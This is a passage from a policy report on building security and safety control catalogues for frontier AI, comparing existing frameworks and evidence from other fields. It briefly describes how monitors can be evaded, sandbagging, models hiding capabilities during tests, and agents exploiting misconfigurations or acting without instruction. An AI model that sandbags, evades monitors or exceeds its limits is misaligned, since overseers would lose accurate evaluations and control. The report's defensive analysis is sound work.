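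The matrix has most of what a catalogue needs. A spreadsheet lists each control's owner, the stage of the system's life and the relevant threats. Separate guidelines explain how to implement and audit the controls, and a company can use a set of 320 questions to assess itself or have an outsider assess it. The company can then publish its own assessment in a register or pay for an outside audit that leads to certification. The matrix also divides responsibilities between five kinds of organisation, from the company that provides a model to the customer that uses it.

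Most of the structure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services. Only one of the 18 domains, Model Security, is entirely new. Its 13 controls cover topics such as poisoned models, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and the protection of weights. Both a bank that rents a chatbot and a frontier developer need the other 17 domains, but those were easier to write because SP 800-53 already covered much of the same material.

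Bregkou compares the matrix with other frameworks, including NIST's AI RMF and its companion profile for generative AI. Of the matrix's 247 controls, only 18 have a full match in those two documents, 119 have a partial match and 110 have none. Many of the unmatched controls cover things like data centres and encryption keys, which NIST deliberately leaves to SP 800-53. The comparison also doesn't count the outcomes in NIST's framework for which the matrix has no control, so it can't show whether the matrix is complete, or more complete than NIST's guidance.

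For frontier AI, the larger problem is the choice of threats. Bregkou lists model manipulation, poisoned data, leaks of sensitive data, disrupted supply chains and the rapid discovery of software flaws, which are concerns for a company that depends on AI. The list does not include the help a model might give to someone building a biological weapon.

### What developers have written about safety

The FMF has published the fullest account of how developers try to prevent that kind of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) draws on the practices of its members and covers three areas of risk:

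- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- advanced cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure
- dangerous autonomous behaviour, including AI that improves itself or does AI research unsupervised.

The FMF sorts the measures into five types. Developers can limit the dangerous information a model contains, for example by removing it from the training data. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests. They can detect harmful use and step in. They can also control who has access to the model and what the model itself can access. Finally, they can help the rest of society defend itself, for instance by supporting better screening of DNA orders.

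The FMF's account is valuable for a catalogue because it includes the controls' weaknesses. Filtering the training data can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model may still infer dangerous methods from harmless facts. Retraining a model on a few dozen harmful examples can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model may be reversible with modest effort.

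The section on detection comes closest to the level of detail in SP 800-53. It compares several ways of spotting harmful use. Asking a language model whether a conversation looks dangerous is easy to set up but slow and costly at scale. A purpose-built classifier takes longer to develop but costs less to run. A linear probe is a very simple program that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with harm. Probes are cheap and fast, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model, and they may miss unfamiliar cases.

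Some of these layers can share a weakness. The FMF says the language model doing the checking can be another copy of the model it monitors, in which case one trick may well fool both. It also warns that people can get past such a checker by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading the steps over several accounts.

The FMF did not intend its report as a catalogue. The report has no numbered entries, blanks to fill in or minimum set, and most of its sentences describe what developers "may" or "could" do. It says that its list is not exhaustive and that some measures will not suit every model. It excludes organisational security, risk governance and safety culture, so it has little on theft by employees or on who may stop a release. It also dates from June 2025, which is old for this field, and the FMF itself expected some measures to become less effective.

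### Agents that act without instruction

In October 2026 three US agencies filled part of the gap on autonomous behaviour. NIST's centre for frontier AI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the agencies' document applies especially to models not yet released and to those with reduced safeguards.

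The agencies wanted to prevent and manage events in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so breaks through limits its operator has set. They distinguish these events, where the AI system is the source of the harm, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target. An agent might also cause harm without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment, contacting outsiders or moving machinery.

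The ten practices run from preparation and detection through response and recovery to reporting, and each divides into numbered steps. In the first practice, for example, the agencies advise developers to:

- give an agent access only to what it needs for its task
- limit its network connections, where possible to a list of approved addresses
- block the routes by which it could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored
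- build a way to stop it quickly
- expect it to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

These steps are safety controls, though the agencies don't call them that. The first is a version of AC-6 that applies to an agent instead of an employee. But when the agencies link a step to existing guidance, they mainly use the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which are more general than the controls in SP 800-53. The steps also lack numbers to fill in, so an assessor could confirm that a developer has a way to stop an agent but would have no agreed standard for how quickly it must work. The agencies advise developers to score incidents by severity, but list severity scores among the areas for future work.

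The definition also excludes incidents in which a hacker takes over an agent with hidden instructions or a person asks the agent to do harm. In both cases, the agencies regard the agent as instructed.

NIST may publish more guidance. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report. It suggested that NIST explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents.

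### Lists of threats and lists of measures

Two other kinds of resource would help an author but don't supply finished controls. The first kind starts from attacks, as in MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), the counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* uses ATLAS and NIST's standards to help organisations select and assess security controls. For example, an organisation worried about poisoned training data can start with that threat and find the controls that should reduce it.

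ATLAS and SAFE-AI cover attacks against models but not attacks that use them, so they supply half of the threat index that Ee and colleagues wanted. The catalogue's author could adopt them, though they may not suit every purpose. RAND considered ATLAS for its work on model weights but made its own list so that it could concentrate on theft.

The second kind of resource collects measures that others have proposed. The largest is a public database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its partners. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents dated 2023 to 2025. It sorted them into four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability) and 23 subcategories. Only 16 measures did not fit any of these.

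The 831 measures can't be compared directly with the 1,000 or so controls in SP 800-53. Saeri and colleagues took the measures from overlapping documents, so the same idea can appear several times in different words. Two of the documents, a NIST profile for generative AI and a British government paper, supplied 373 of the entries. Another 16 came from a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which has since been finalised.

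Many entries are also too vague to check. For example, CONTROL-037 in a framework by Eisenberg and colleagues is to "implement AI alignment validation system", as a defence against AI that pursues its own goals. Nobody has a reliable way to validate alignment, so an assessor would have to accept whatever system the developer had. Four of the 13 documents also do not link their measures to risks.

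The database is most useful for showing where people use the same term to mean different things. Saeri and colleagues found that authors used "red teaming" (testing a system by attacking it) for different activities, done by different people. They also tried using language models to extract the measures, but the models sometimes invented, merged or missed them, so people did the work by hand. Models have improved since, but anyone assembling a catalogue automatically should still check the result against the original documents.

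### Which risks still lack controls

The table below compares how the five main bodies of work cover six risks. It leaves out ATLAS, SAFE-AI and the MIT database, which mostly point to measures others have written. "Direct" means a document has measures written for the risk. "Partial" means it touches on the risk or deals with one part of it. Internal deployment means a developer's use of its own powerful models inside the company, often before release.

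| | COSIS outline | RAND (2024) and SL5 draft | AI Controls Matrix | FMF report | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | January 2026 | 2024; June 2026 | July 2026 | June 2025 | October 2026 |
| Size | 59 proposed controls | Benchmarks for five levels; 43 controls | 247 control objectives | Five types of measure, unnumbered | Ten practices with numbered steps |
| Written for | Users of predictive AI | Frontier developers | Providers and users of AI | Mainly frontier developers | Developers and testers of agents |
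| Weight theft | Partial | Direct | Direct | **Empty** | Partial |
| Insider threat | Partial | Direct | Partial | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Harmful use | **Empty** | **Empty** | Partial | Direct | **Empty** |
| Dangerous autonomous behaviour | Partial | Partial | Partial | Direct | Direct |
| Internal deployment | **Empty** | Direct | **Empty** | Partial | Direct |
| Incident response | Partial | Partial | Direct | Partial | Direct |

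Eight of the 30 cells are empty. Every row has at least one filled cell, so an author would have existing material to start from on every risk. But no single source covers all six risks, and a developer that wanted to cover them all would have to combine at least three documents with different terms and levels of detail. For example, the FMF's "access control" includes deciding which customers may use a model and what the model may do, while SP 800-53 uses the phrase for a family of security controls.

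Existing work covers weight theft and insider threat best. The FMF and the three agencies left out human thieves, but RAND and the SL5 Task Force address these risks directly, and their controls are already organized into baselines and overlays. The remaining tasks are to add the ordinary measures that the SL5 draft assumes are in place and to decide how much protection a given model needs.

The two drafts cover internal deployment better than one might expect, given how little public attention it gets. Thiergart and colleagues took as their main case a company close to automating its own AI research, and the three agencies wrote mainly about models in training and testing. Both drafts deal with containing a model, but neither covers who inside the company may put a new model to work, on what, and after which tests.

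The Cloud Security Alliance has a control on testing the response to AI incidents, and the three agencies have a full sequence for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Coverage is weakest for the theft of model weights. RAND excluded plans for limiting the harm after a theft, and the SL5 draft's main contribution is a control that calls for a team to handle insider threats.

Harmful use has the most empty cells of any row, and it is the risk that most clearly separates frontier AI from the systems SP 800-53 was made for. Only the FMF addresses it directly, and the FMF's text is the hardest of the five to audit. For example, the FMF doesn't specify which conversations a probe must cover, how soon the developer must retrain it after changing the model, or what share of test attacks it must catch. Somebody would have to decide all three to turn the passage on probes into a control.

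## Have control catalogues worked in other fields?

Several industries have followed common lists of security controls for years. The evidence that these lists help is fairly good for basic controls against common attacks, but much weaker for large catalogues such as SP 800-53 and for defence against state hackers. Many figures come from comparing organisations that adopted controls with others that did not, and careful organisations would probably have had fewer breaches anyway.

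### Eight US security regimes

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest review. It compares seven US regimes that require or encourage private organisations to adopt common security standards. It also draws on an eighth, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), through which the government approves cloud services.

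| What the regime protects | Who runs it | What Mitch and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants (CFATS) | Government | The government left its cybersecurity guidance unrevised for more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023 |
| The power grid (NERC CIP) | An industry body with a federal regulator | Some companies did not fully follow the standards while they were voluntary |
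| Nuclear power plants | Government | Operators need a licence and can lose it if they break the rules |
| Classified information held by contractors (NISP) | Government | Many small firms find the rules a barrier to government work |
| Other sensitive defence information (DFARS) | Government | Contractors vouched for themselves, and auditors later found gaps |
| Health records (HIPAA) | Government | Auditors found widespread non-compliance |
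| Payment card data (PCI DSS) | Industry | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure firms got certificates |
| Cloud services used by government (FedRAMP) | Government | Delays led some agencies to use services without approval |

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs four things: clear requirements, checks on compliance, ways to enforce it, and a body with the authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. A control catalogue supplies only the requirements, and most of the failures in the table came from problems with the other three. For example, the health department lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023. At one point it had 60 investigators to enforce a law that covers more than a million organisations.

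Self-assessment did especially badly. The Department of Defense at first let contractors assess their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts. The health department also relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years, and when it began auditing, it found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The requirements already existed in both cases, so a better list would not have solved the problem.

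Case studies like these can show how a regime fails, but not how many breaches it prevents. Mitch and colleagues say they can't judge which approach gives the best security because too little data is public. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, mainly about how the government could help AI developers. Few of them worked at AI companies at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

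### Four models for frontier AI

From this work Mitch and colleagues developed four models for the security of frontier AI, and rated each one:

| Model | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law binds all developers of high-risk models. Officials inspect them, test their defences and can fine or suspend them | High | High | High |
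| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP approves developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, outside auditors check its members, and members that fail can lose their certificates | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government support | Developers choose their own practices. The government shares intelligence and offers help with standards, staff vetting and security tests | Low | Low | Low |

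The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover security but not safety. They assume, plausibly, that the easier it is for a developer to stay out of a regime, the less the regime can require of it. A developer that finds the federal programme too strict can give up federal customers, and one that dislikes the consortium's rules need not join. Mitch and colleagues think mandatory standards have the best chance of stopping state hackers but would cost the industry most.

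A control catalogue would be useful under all four models. Three of them depend on enforcing common requirements, and under the fourth, the government would help write standards. Mitch and colleagues did not draft the controls themselves because standards for AI security were still developing.

### How many flaws the basic controls block

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is easier to evaluate than SP 800-53 because it covers only five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection, and software updates. It began in 2014, and the government requires it for some contracts. For the basic certificate, a company completes a self-assessment that an outside body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems.

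In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Such, Ciholas and colleagues examined how many known software flaws these controls would neutralise. They drew 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. To see which flaws applied in practice, they examined the equipment, software and working practices of four small British firms in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would stop an attacker from exploiting each flaw.

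Of the 200 flaws, 137 left at least one firm exposed. The controls would have fully dealt with 95 (69.3%), partly dealt with 40 (29.2%) and had no effect on two (1.5%). In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would have stayed at risk until the software or hardware supplier released a fix. Keeping software up to date contributed more than any other control.

A government evaluation cites an earlier report by the same team for a higher figure, that the controls mitigate 99% of such flaws. That figure appears to count partial protection as success, since 135 out of 137 is 98.5%.

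The design avoids the selection problem, because Such and colleagues considered the same firms with and without the controls. But they assessed the controls on paper, without launching any attacks. They assumed the firms would apply the controls almost perfectly, and warned that certified firms might not. They considered only attackers who exploit flaws remotely with widely available tools, which leaves out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks.

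The government evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), is based mainly on surveys of 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Among the users, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats. One large company learned through the scheme that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their working lives.

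However, confidence is a poor measure of security. Pye Tait Consulting found that organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their security as those with one, and suspected overconfidence. The evaluators did not try to count successful attacks, because organisations may suffer them rarely or be reluctant to disclose them. The sample of users was not random, because the invitations went through certification bodies, some of which may not have passed them on.

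The evaluators asked users to rate, from 1 to 10, how fully they would have adopted each of the five sets of controls without the scheme. The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If users were right, the scheme mostly certified what they would have done anyway. But they may have overstated how much they would have done, and several said in interviews that certification had exposed weaknesses they had missed.

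### Fewer insurance claims

Insurance claims are a better measure because they record actual losses. Pye Tait Consulting cites 2022 data in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. In an October 2024 speech, published by the UK government as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister gave a newer figure of 92% and said it proved that the scheme worked.

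The published percentages cannot show how much of the difference in claims the controls caused, because certified firms may have been more careful to begin with. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, which is fewer than 1%. Such a small group is unlikely to be typical. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 100 policies and careless firms make five. If all the certified firms were careful and all the others careless, certified firms would make 80% fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing. Real firms do not divide so neatly, and I would be surprised if selection explained the whole difference.

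One company's experience avoids part of this problem. The wealth manager St James's Place requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of advisers. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, quotes it in the *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* as reporting about 80% fewer security incidents. Every adviser had to join, so the drop can't be explained by careful advisers choosing to join. But IASME mentions no comparison group, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

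Insurance data can also help to compare individual controls. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and reported incidents. For each control, it divided the chance of a claim or incident among companies without the control by the chance among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have one. These are some of the results:

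| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings across all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed limits on administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Practice phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |

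The limits on administrator rights are close to AC-6, the control on least privilege, so the ratio of 2.92 is encouraging for a catalogue modelled on SP 800-53. But the figures are hard to read as the effects of single controls, because Marsh McLennan looked at each control separately and warns that companies tend to adopt them together. The largest ratio depends on the 4% of companies that lacked tools to enforce secure settings, and a company without something so common has probably neglected other things too. Oddly, quick repair of high-severity flaws went with a bigger difference than quick repair of critical flaws, which are worse. One explanation is that only very diligent companies set themselves the stricter target of repairing high-severity flaws quickly.

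Multifactor authentication had a surprisingly weak record. Companies that required it for administrator accounts had slightly more claims and incidents than those that did not, with a ratio of 0.85. Companies that required it for remote log-ins, administrator accounts and their most sensitive systems had fewer, with a ratio of 1.44. A catalogue entry that recorded only whether a company "uses multifactor authentication" would not distinguish between these two groups.

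The broker's later research, announced in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), also suggests that how widely a company uses a control matters. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations with software to detect intruders was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. This gradual relationship is somewhat better evidence that the software helps than a comparison of companies with and without it, though the most careful companies probably also cover the most machines.

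The same research found that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Rehearsals could keep a small incident from becoming serious. They may also encourage better security generally, as Marsh McLennan argues, or well-run companies may simply be more likely to rehearse.

### What FedRAMP costs

FedRAMP is the closest test of SP 800-53 outside the government's own computers. A cloud company has to implement one of the programme's baselines and pass an outside assessment before federal agencies may use its service. The usual complaints are about cost and delay.

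*Cloud Security* (2024), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has the most detailed cost figures. Eight cloud companies estimated spending between $300,000 and $3.7 million on authorisation. Agencies that sponsored a service through the process mostly estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000.

Some of the variation comes from which costs the companies counted. One company's figure of about $367,000 covered only its outside assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its systems. GAO questioned only 13 companies and six agencies, and warned that their experiences may not be typical. Companies that had built their services for commercial customers said adapting them to federal rules was expensive and slow.

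Delays have since fallen. GSA (2025), the agency that runs FedRAMP, said that authorisation had taken more than a year on average in 2024 and now took about five weeks. The improvement is probably smaller than that, because FedRAMP (2025) described five weeks as the typical time for its review, which would leave out the time a company spends preparing. Still, by July the programme had completed 114 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year, more than twice as many as in all of 2024.

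FedRAMP is also replacing much of its paperwork with automated checks, in a new process called 20x. It finalised the rules in June 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). In November the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full process at a level close to the old moderate baseline (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

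GAO studied how agencies used FedRAMP, what it cost and what went wrong, but not whether approved services had fewer breaches. The programme shows that companies can, at a cost, put a large part of SP 800-53 in place and have outsiders check it, but it is weak evidence that doing so prevents attacks. Coverage was also incomplete. Nine agencies told the White House budget office that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP approval in late 2022, although the rules required it.

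### Ticking boxes

The main objection to catalogues is that an organisation can complete the list and still neglect the risk. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing the list has made them secure. The list can then do harm by leading managers to stop worrying about attacks.

Certified organisations do get breached. In *Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on Cyber Essentials, Cooper (2023) cites high-profile compromises at UK organisations that held the certificate at the time, and investigates how a simple attack from the internet could get past controls meant to stop it. Certification is therefore no guarantee against a breach, but we can't conclude that the scheme fails without knowing how often similar organisations without a certificate get breached.

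In research by Pye Tait Consulting, 53 organisations had certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company can pass an audit of how it manages security and still lack some basic controls.

The usual reply is that controls should specify an outcome, so that a company cannot comply just by buying a product or writing a policy, and that somebody independent should check the result. FedRAMP is moving in this direction. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) describes an overhaul that stresses security outcomes and has providers continuously look for and fix weaknesses. The director, Pete Waterman, argued that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should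 not sell to the government.

The defence and health audits support the case for independent checks, because they found failures that self-assessment had missed. But assessors vary in quality. Two cloud companies told GAO that assessors interpreted FedRAMP's requirements inconsistently. Cloud companies also choose and pay for their own assessors, which gives them a reason to avoid strict ones. One company said it had struggled to find an assessor that suited its priorities and budget.

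Independent review also achieves little if nobody acts on it. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) investigated FedRAMP's approval of a large Microsoft cloud product. For years, Microsoft had failed to explain fully how it protected sensitive data moving between servers. In 2024 federal reviewers complained about the lack of detailed security documentation and could not vouch for the product, but FedRAMP authorised it anyway. A former National Security Agency computer scientist called the result "security theater". The reviewers did more than tick boxes, since they noticed that important information was missing, but FedRAMP did not make approval depend on Microsoft providing it.

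### What carries over to frontier AI

The case for basic security controls carries over well to AI developers, because they run ordinary software on ordinary networks. An attacker who exploits an unpatched server or a careless administrator can reach model weights as easily as payroll records. The evidence for these controls comes from decades of recorded flaws, breaches and insurance claims.

The evidence is less useful for the higher levels of security that frontier developers may need. Such and colleagues left out targeted attacks and insiders. Cyber Essentials was never meant to stop advanced attackers, whereas the SL5 draft is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. A developer has good reason to believe that installing software updates promptly will keep out common criminals, but has to rely largely on expert judgement about what would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

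Cost and oversight should be smaller problems than in most of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied. A few million dollars is a serious expense for a small cloud company but a minor one for a frontier developer. There are also few enough frontier developers for a regulator to inspect them all, which the US health department could never do with a million organisations. Delay is a bigger worry, because developers release new models every few months and an authorisation that took a year could arrive after the model was obsolete.

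Many safety controls lack a track record, and building one will be hard. Developers can test a filter against known tricks, but they have little evidence of how much serious harm it prevents in use, because the worst harms are rare or have never happened. Mitch and colleagues similarly note that there is little precedent for private AI companies' security lapses causing serious harm to society. Insurers cannot provide this evidence soon either, since calculating a ratio like Marsh McLennan's requires many companies and many claims, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

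The method that Such and colleagues used would be easier to copy. Researchers could collect known ways of getting dangerous help from a model or evading its monitors, draw a random sample, and have two teams independently test which controls stop each one. That would require a shared record of these techniques, like the public database of software flaws, with restricted access to the most dangerous entries. The results would go out of date quickly and would not show how much harm a control prevents, but they would give the people writing the catalogue a basis for choosing which safety controls to include in a baseline.

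## How detailed should the controls be?

The right level of detail depends on the control. A catalogue can be fairly exact about who may copy model weights, because security engineers know a lot about restricting access and an assessor can check the result. It should be less exact about how to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, because the methods keep changing and the tests are open to dispute.

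### Rules and principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trade-off with two ways of regulating drivers. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Under the rule, a driver knows in advance that 68 is legal, and a camera can catch anyone doing 80. But the rule also allows driving at 68 in thick fog. The principle would prohibit that, but it leaves room for argument about what speed was reasonable.

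General controls suit developers with different systems and survive changes in technology, but two developers can comply in such different ways that comparing them means little. Exact controls are easier to check, but they go out of date, may not fit a developer's systems and can encourage developers to game them. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars kept emissions low during official tests but not on the road.

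They suggest four questions for setting a limit on how specific a requirement should be: how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. For frontier AI, the answers conflict. The risks are poorly understood, which favours principles, but developers have an incentive to spend too little on safety, which favours exact rules or close supervision.

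Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to the nine practices that the British government published in 2023:

- **Fairly specific:** reporting information about models, labelling AI-generated content, and letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws
- **In the middle:** security, including the protection of model weights
- **Fairly abstract:** testing for dangerous capabilities, preventing misuse, checking training data, setting research priorities, and company policies that tie safeguards to capabilities.

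They call the method coarse and are unsure about many of the placements. Overall, they recommend starting mostly with principles, supervising developers closely, and adding rules as good practices emerge. They warn against making voluntary standards too detailed, which is a direct objection to a detailed catalogue.

I think the objection is weaker for a catalogue than for a law, because organisations can choose the controls that suit them. But it is just as strong once a law or contract requires a baseline that includes the control. More detail is also not always better. US nuclear regulators began with specific rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome.

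### Who may read or copy the weights?

The table below shows one security control at four levels of detail. The wording and numbers are the author's own illustrations and do not come from any standard.

| Text of the control | What an assessor would examine | What two developers could do differently | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome.** The developer prevents unauthorised people from reading or copying model weights | The developer's account of its defences, and expert opinion on them | One authorises 500 researchers to copy the weights; the other authorises nobody | Very little, unless weights stop being worth stealing |
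| **General control.** People and programs get access only for an approved task, and the developer logs and reviews their access | Approvals, logs and the dates of reviews | One approves access for a year; the other for an hour | Attackers find a route that needs no account, such as reading a chip's memory |
| **Control with values.** Two people approve each request. Access ends after 8 hours, and the developer reviews all approvals every 30 days | A sample of requests, and an attempt to get in with only one approval | One takes both approvers from the same team; the other takes one from the security staff | AI agents make so many requests that people cannot consider each one |
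| **Exact requirement.** At most 20 named employees may request access, using hardware keys. The connection out of the weights network carries at most 10 gigabytes a day | The names, the keys and a measurement of the connection | Little beyond the make of the keys | Engineers compress the model so much that a thief could copy it quickly |

The third level is probably best for most developers, because an assessor can find a breach without first deciding what counts as adequate.

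The fourth level adds a useful limit but expresses it badly. Suppose the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and a thief using the whole connection would need 200 days to copy them. If engineers then found a way to shrink a usable copy to a tenth of the size, the thief would need only 20 days, and the developer would still be complying. A better rule would require that copying the smallest useful version take at least 200 days. The developer would then have to slow the connection as compression improved.

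Developers already describe controls at about the third level, but without the numbers. Anthropic's (2026) page of updates to its safety policy includes plans from October 2024 to require several people to authorise access to weights. Access would be temporary, with the fewest possible permissions, and the employee would need a hardware device and a stated reason. Anthropic called the plans non-binding. It did not say how long "temporary" was, so readers could not tell how strict the control would be.

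### Blocking help with biological weapons

The second table does the same for a safety control. Its wording and numbers are again the author's own illustrations. The "laboratory tasks" are harmless exercises that require some of the same skills as making a weapon.

| Text of the control | What an assessor would examine | What two developers could do differently | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
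| **Outcome.** The model does not significantly help anyone to make a biological weapon | The developer's argument and test results, and expert opinion on both | One removes dangerous biology from the training data; the other keeps it and blocks dangerous answers | Little, though it would achieve less if a freely available model gave the same help |
| **General control.** The developer tests each model for this ability before release. If the model has it, the developer trains it to refuse and runs a separate filter on requests and answers | Test reports, the release decision and the working filter | One tests with exam questions and the other with novices in a laboratory, so only one may conclude that it needs a filter | Models recognise tests and hide what they can do |
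| **Control with values.** If the model raises novices' success on agreed laboratory tasks by 10 percentage points, the filter must stop 95% of attacks by outside experts. The developer must block any new trick within 72 hours | A repeat of both tests, and the record of tricks and repairs | One gives its novices a day to practise with the model; the other gives them a month | The tasks leak into training data, or attackers invent a kind of trick that the experts did not try |
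| **Exact requirement.** The developer runs a named version of a filter at a fixed setting, and refuses every request that mentions any of 60 listed pathogens | The version, the setting and the response to 60 sample requests | Almost nothing | Somebody publishes a trick that beats that version, or a dangerous pathogen is missing from the list |

Here the fourth level could make people less safe. It would block a doctor's question about anthrax but allow one that described a pathogen without naming it. If every developer had to run the same filter, one trick would work against all of them.

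Schuett and colleagues expect techniques for preventing misuse to keep changing. They would therefore have standards bodies set objectives, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and let developers choose the methods. The third level does roughly this, but it relies on two tests that are both open to dispute.

### Why the biological tests are disputed

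An assessor can find out who has access to a model's weights by inspecting the system that grants access, but there is no comparable system to inspect for whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make one, so they use written questions or harmless tasks. Good results on these tests may not predict success in real weapons work, where people also have to obtain materials and avoid detection.

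A low score can mislead too, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model. Schuett and colleagues note that better prompts, tools or further training can significantly raise a model's measured ability, and in 2024 they called such testing "more art than science". That year, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, but it thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

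A model may also perform worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists this as a research topic. If it occurs, OpenAI plans to find a test that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

Even with perfect tests, developers would disagree about where to set the threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry covers models that give novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. The nearest threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and also deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could guide a novice through making a known toxin but not spreading it might cross OpenAI's threshold but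 not Anthropic's.

The point of comparison also matters. OpenAI's fixed date stops the threshold from rising as other AI models improve. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead treats what other public models can do as one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low. That is reasonable for one company's decision, but if every developer reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak safeguards and none would have to improve its own.

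These disputes matter more for the safety control because it uses tests twice, first to decide whether the model needs safeguards and then to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A mistake in the first test is worse, since the developer may then install no filter. A partial remedy is to require the filter unless the developer can show that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic made a similar change in 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below its thresholds.

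### Leaving room for change

There are several ways to make a control checkable without fixing every detail for years. The simplest is to leave a value blank for each organisation to fill in, though a developer can choose an undemanding one. In its outline for predictive AI, for example, NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses quality metrics they set themselves, which can include resilience to known attacks. A catalogue for frontier AI could limit the values allowed in important blanks, such as "at most 30 days", and require a written reason whenever a developer wants to exceed those limits.

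Enhancements help when developers differ in size or risk. The base control on weights could be the general version in the table, with two-person approval and the limit on copying speed as separate enhancements. A small developer could then adopt the base control without claiming protections it cannot afford.

A catalogue could also set a minimum by comparison. Anthropic has committed to keeping its filters at least as robust as the first version of its "Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it uses against chemical and biological misuse. It also wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Neither standard depends on a particular technique, and the second gets harder to meet as the outsiders improve. But an assessor would need access to the old filter to check the first standard, and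 to both groups' results to check the second. The first standard will also become too easy if attackers improve faster than the minimum rises.

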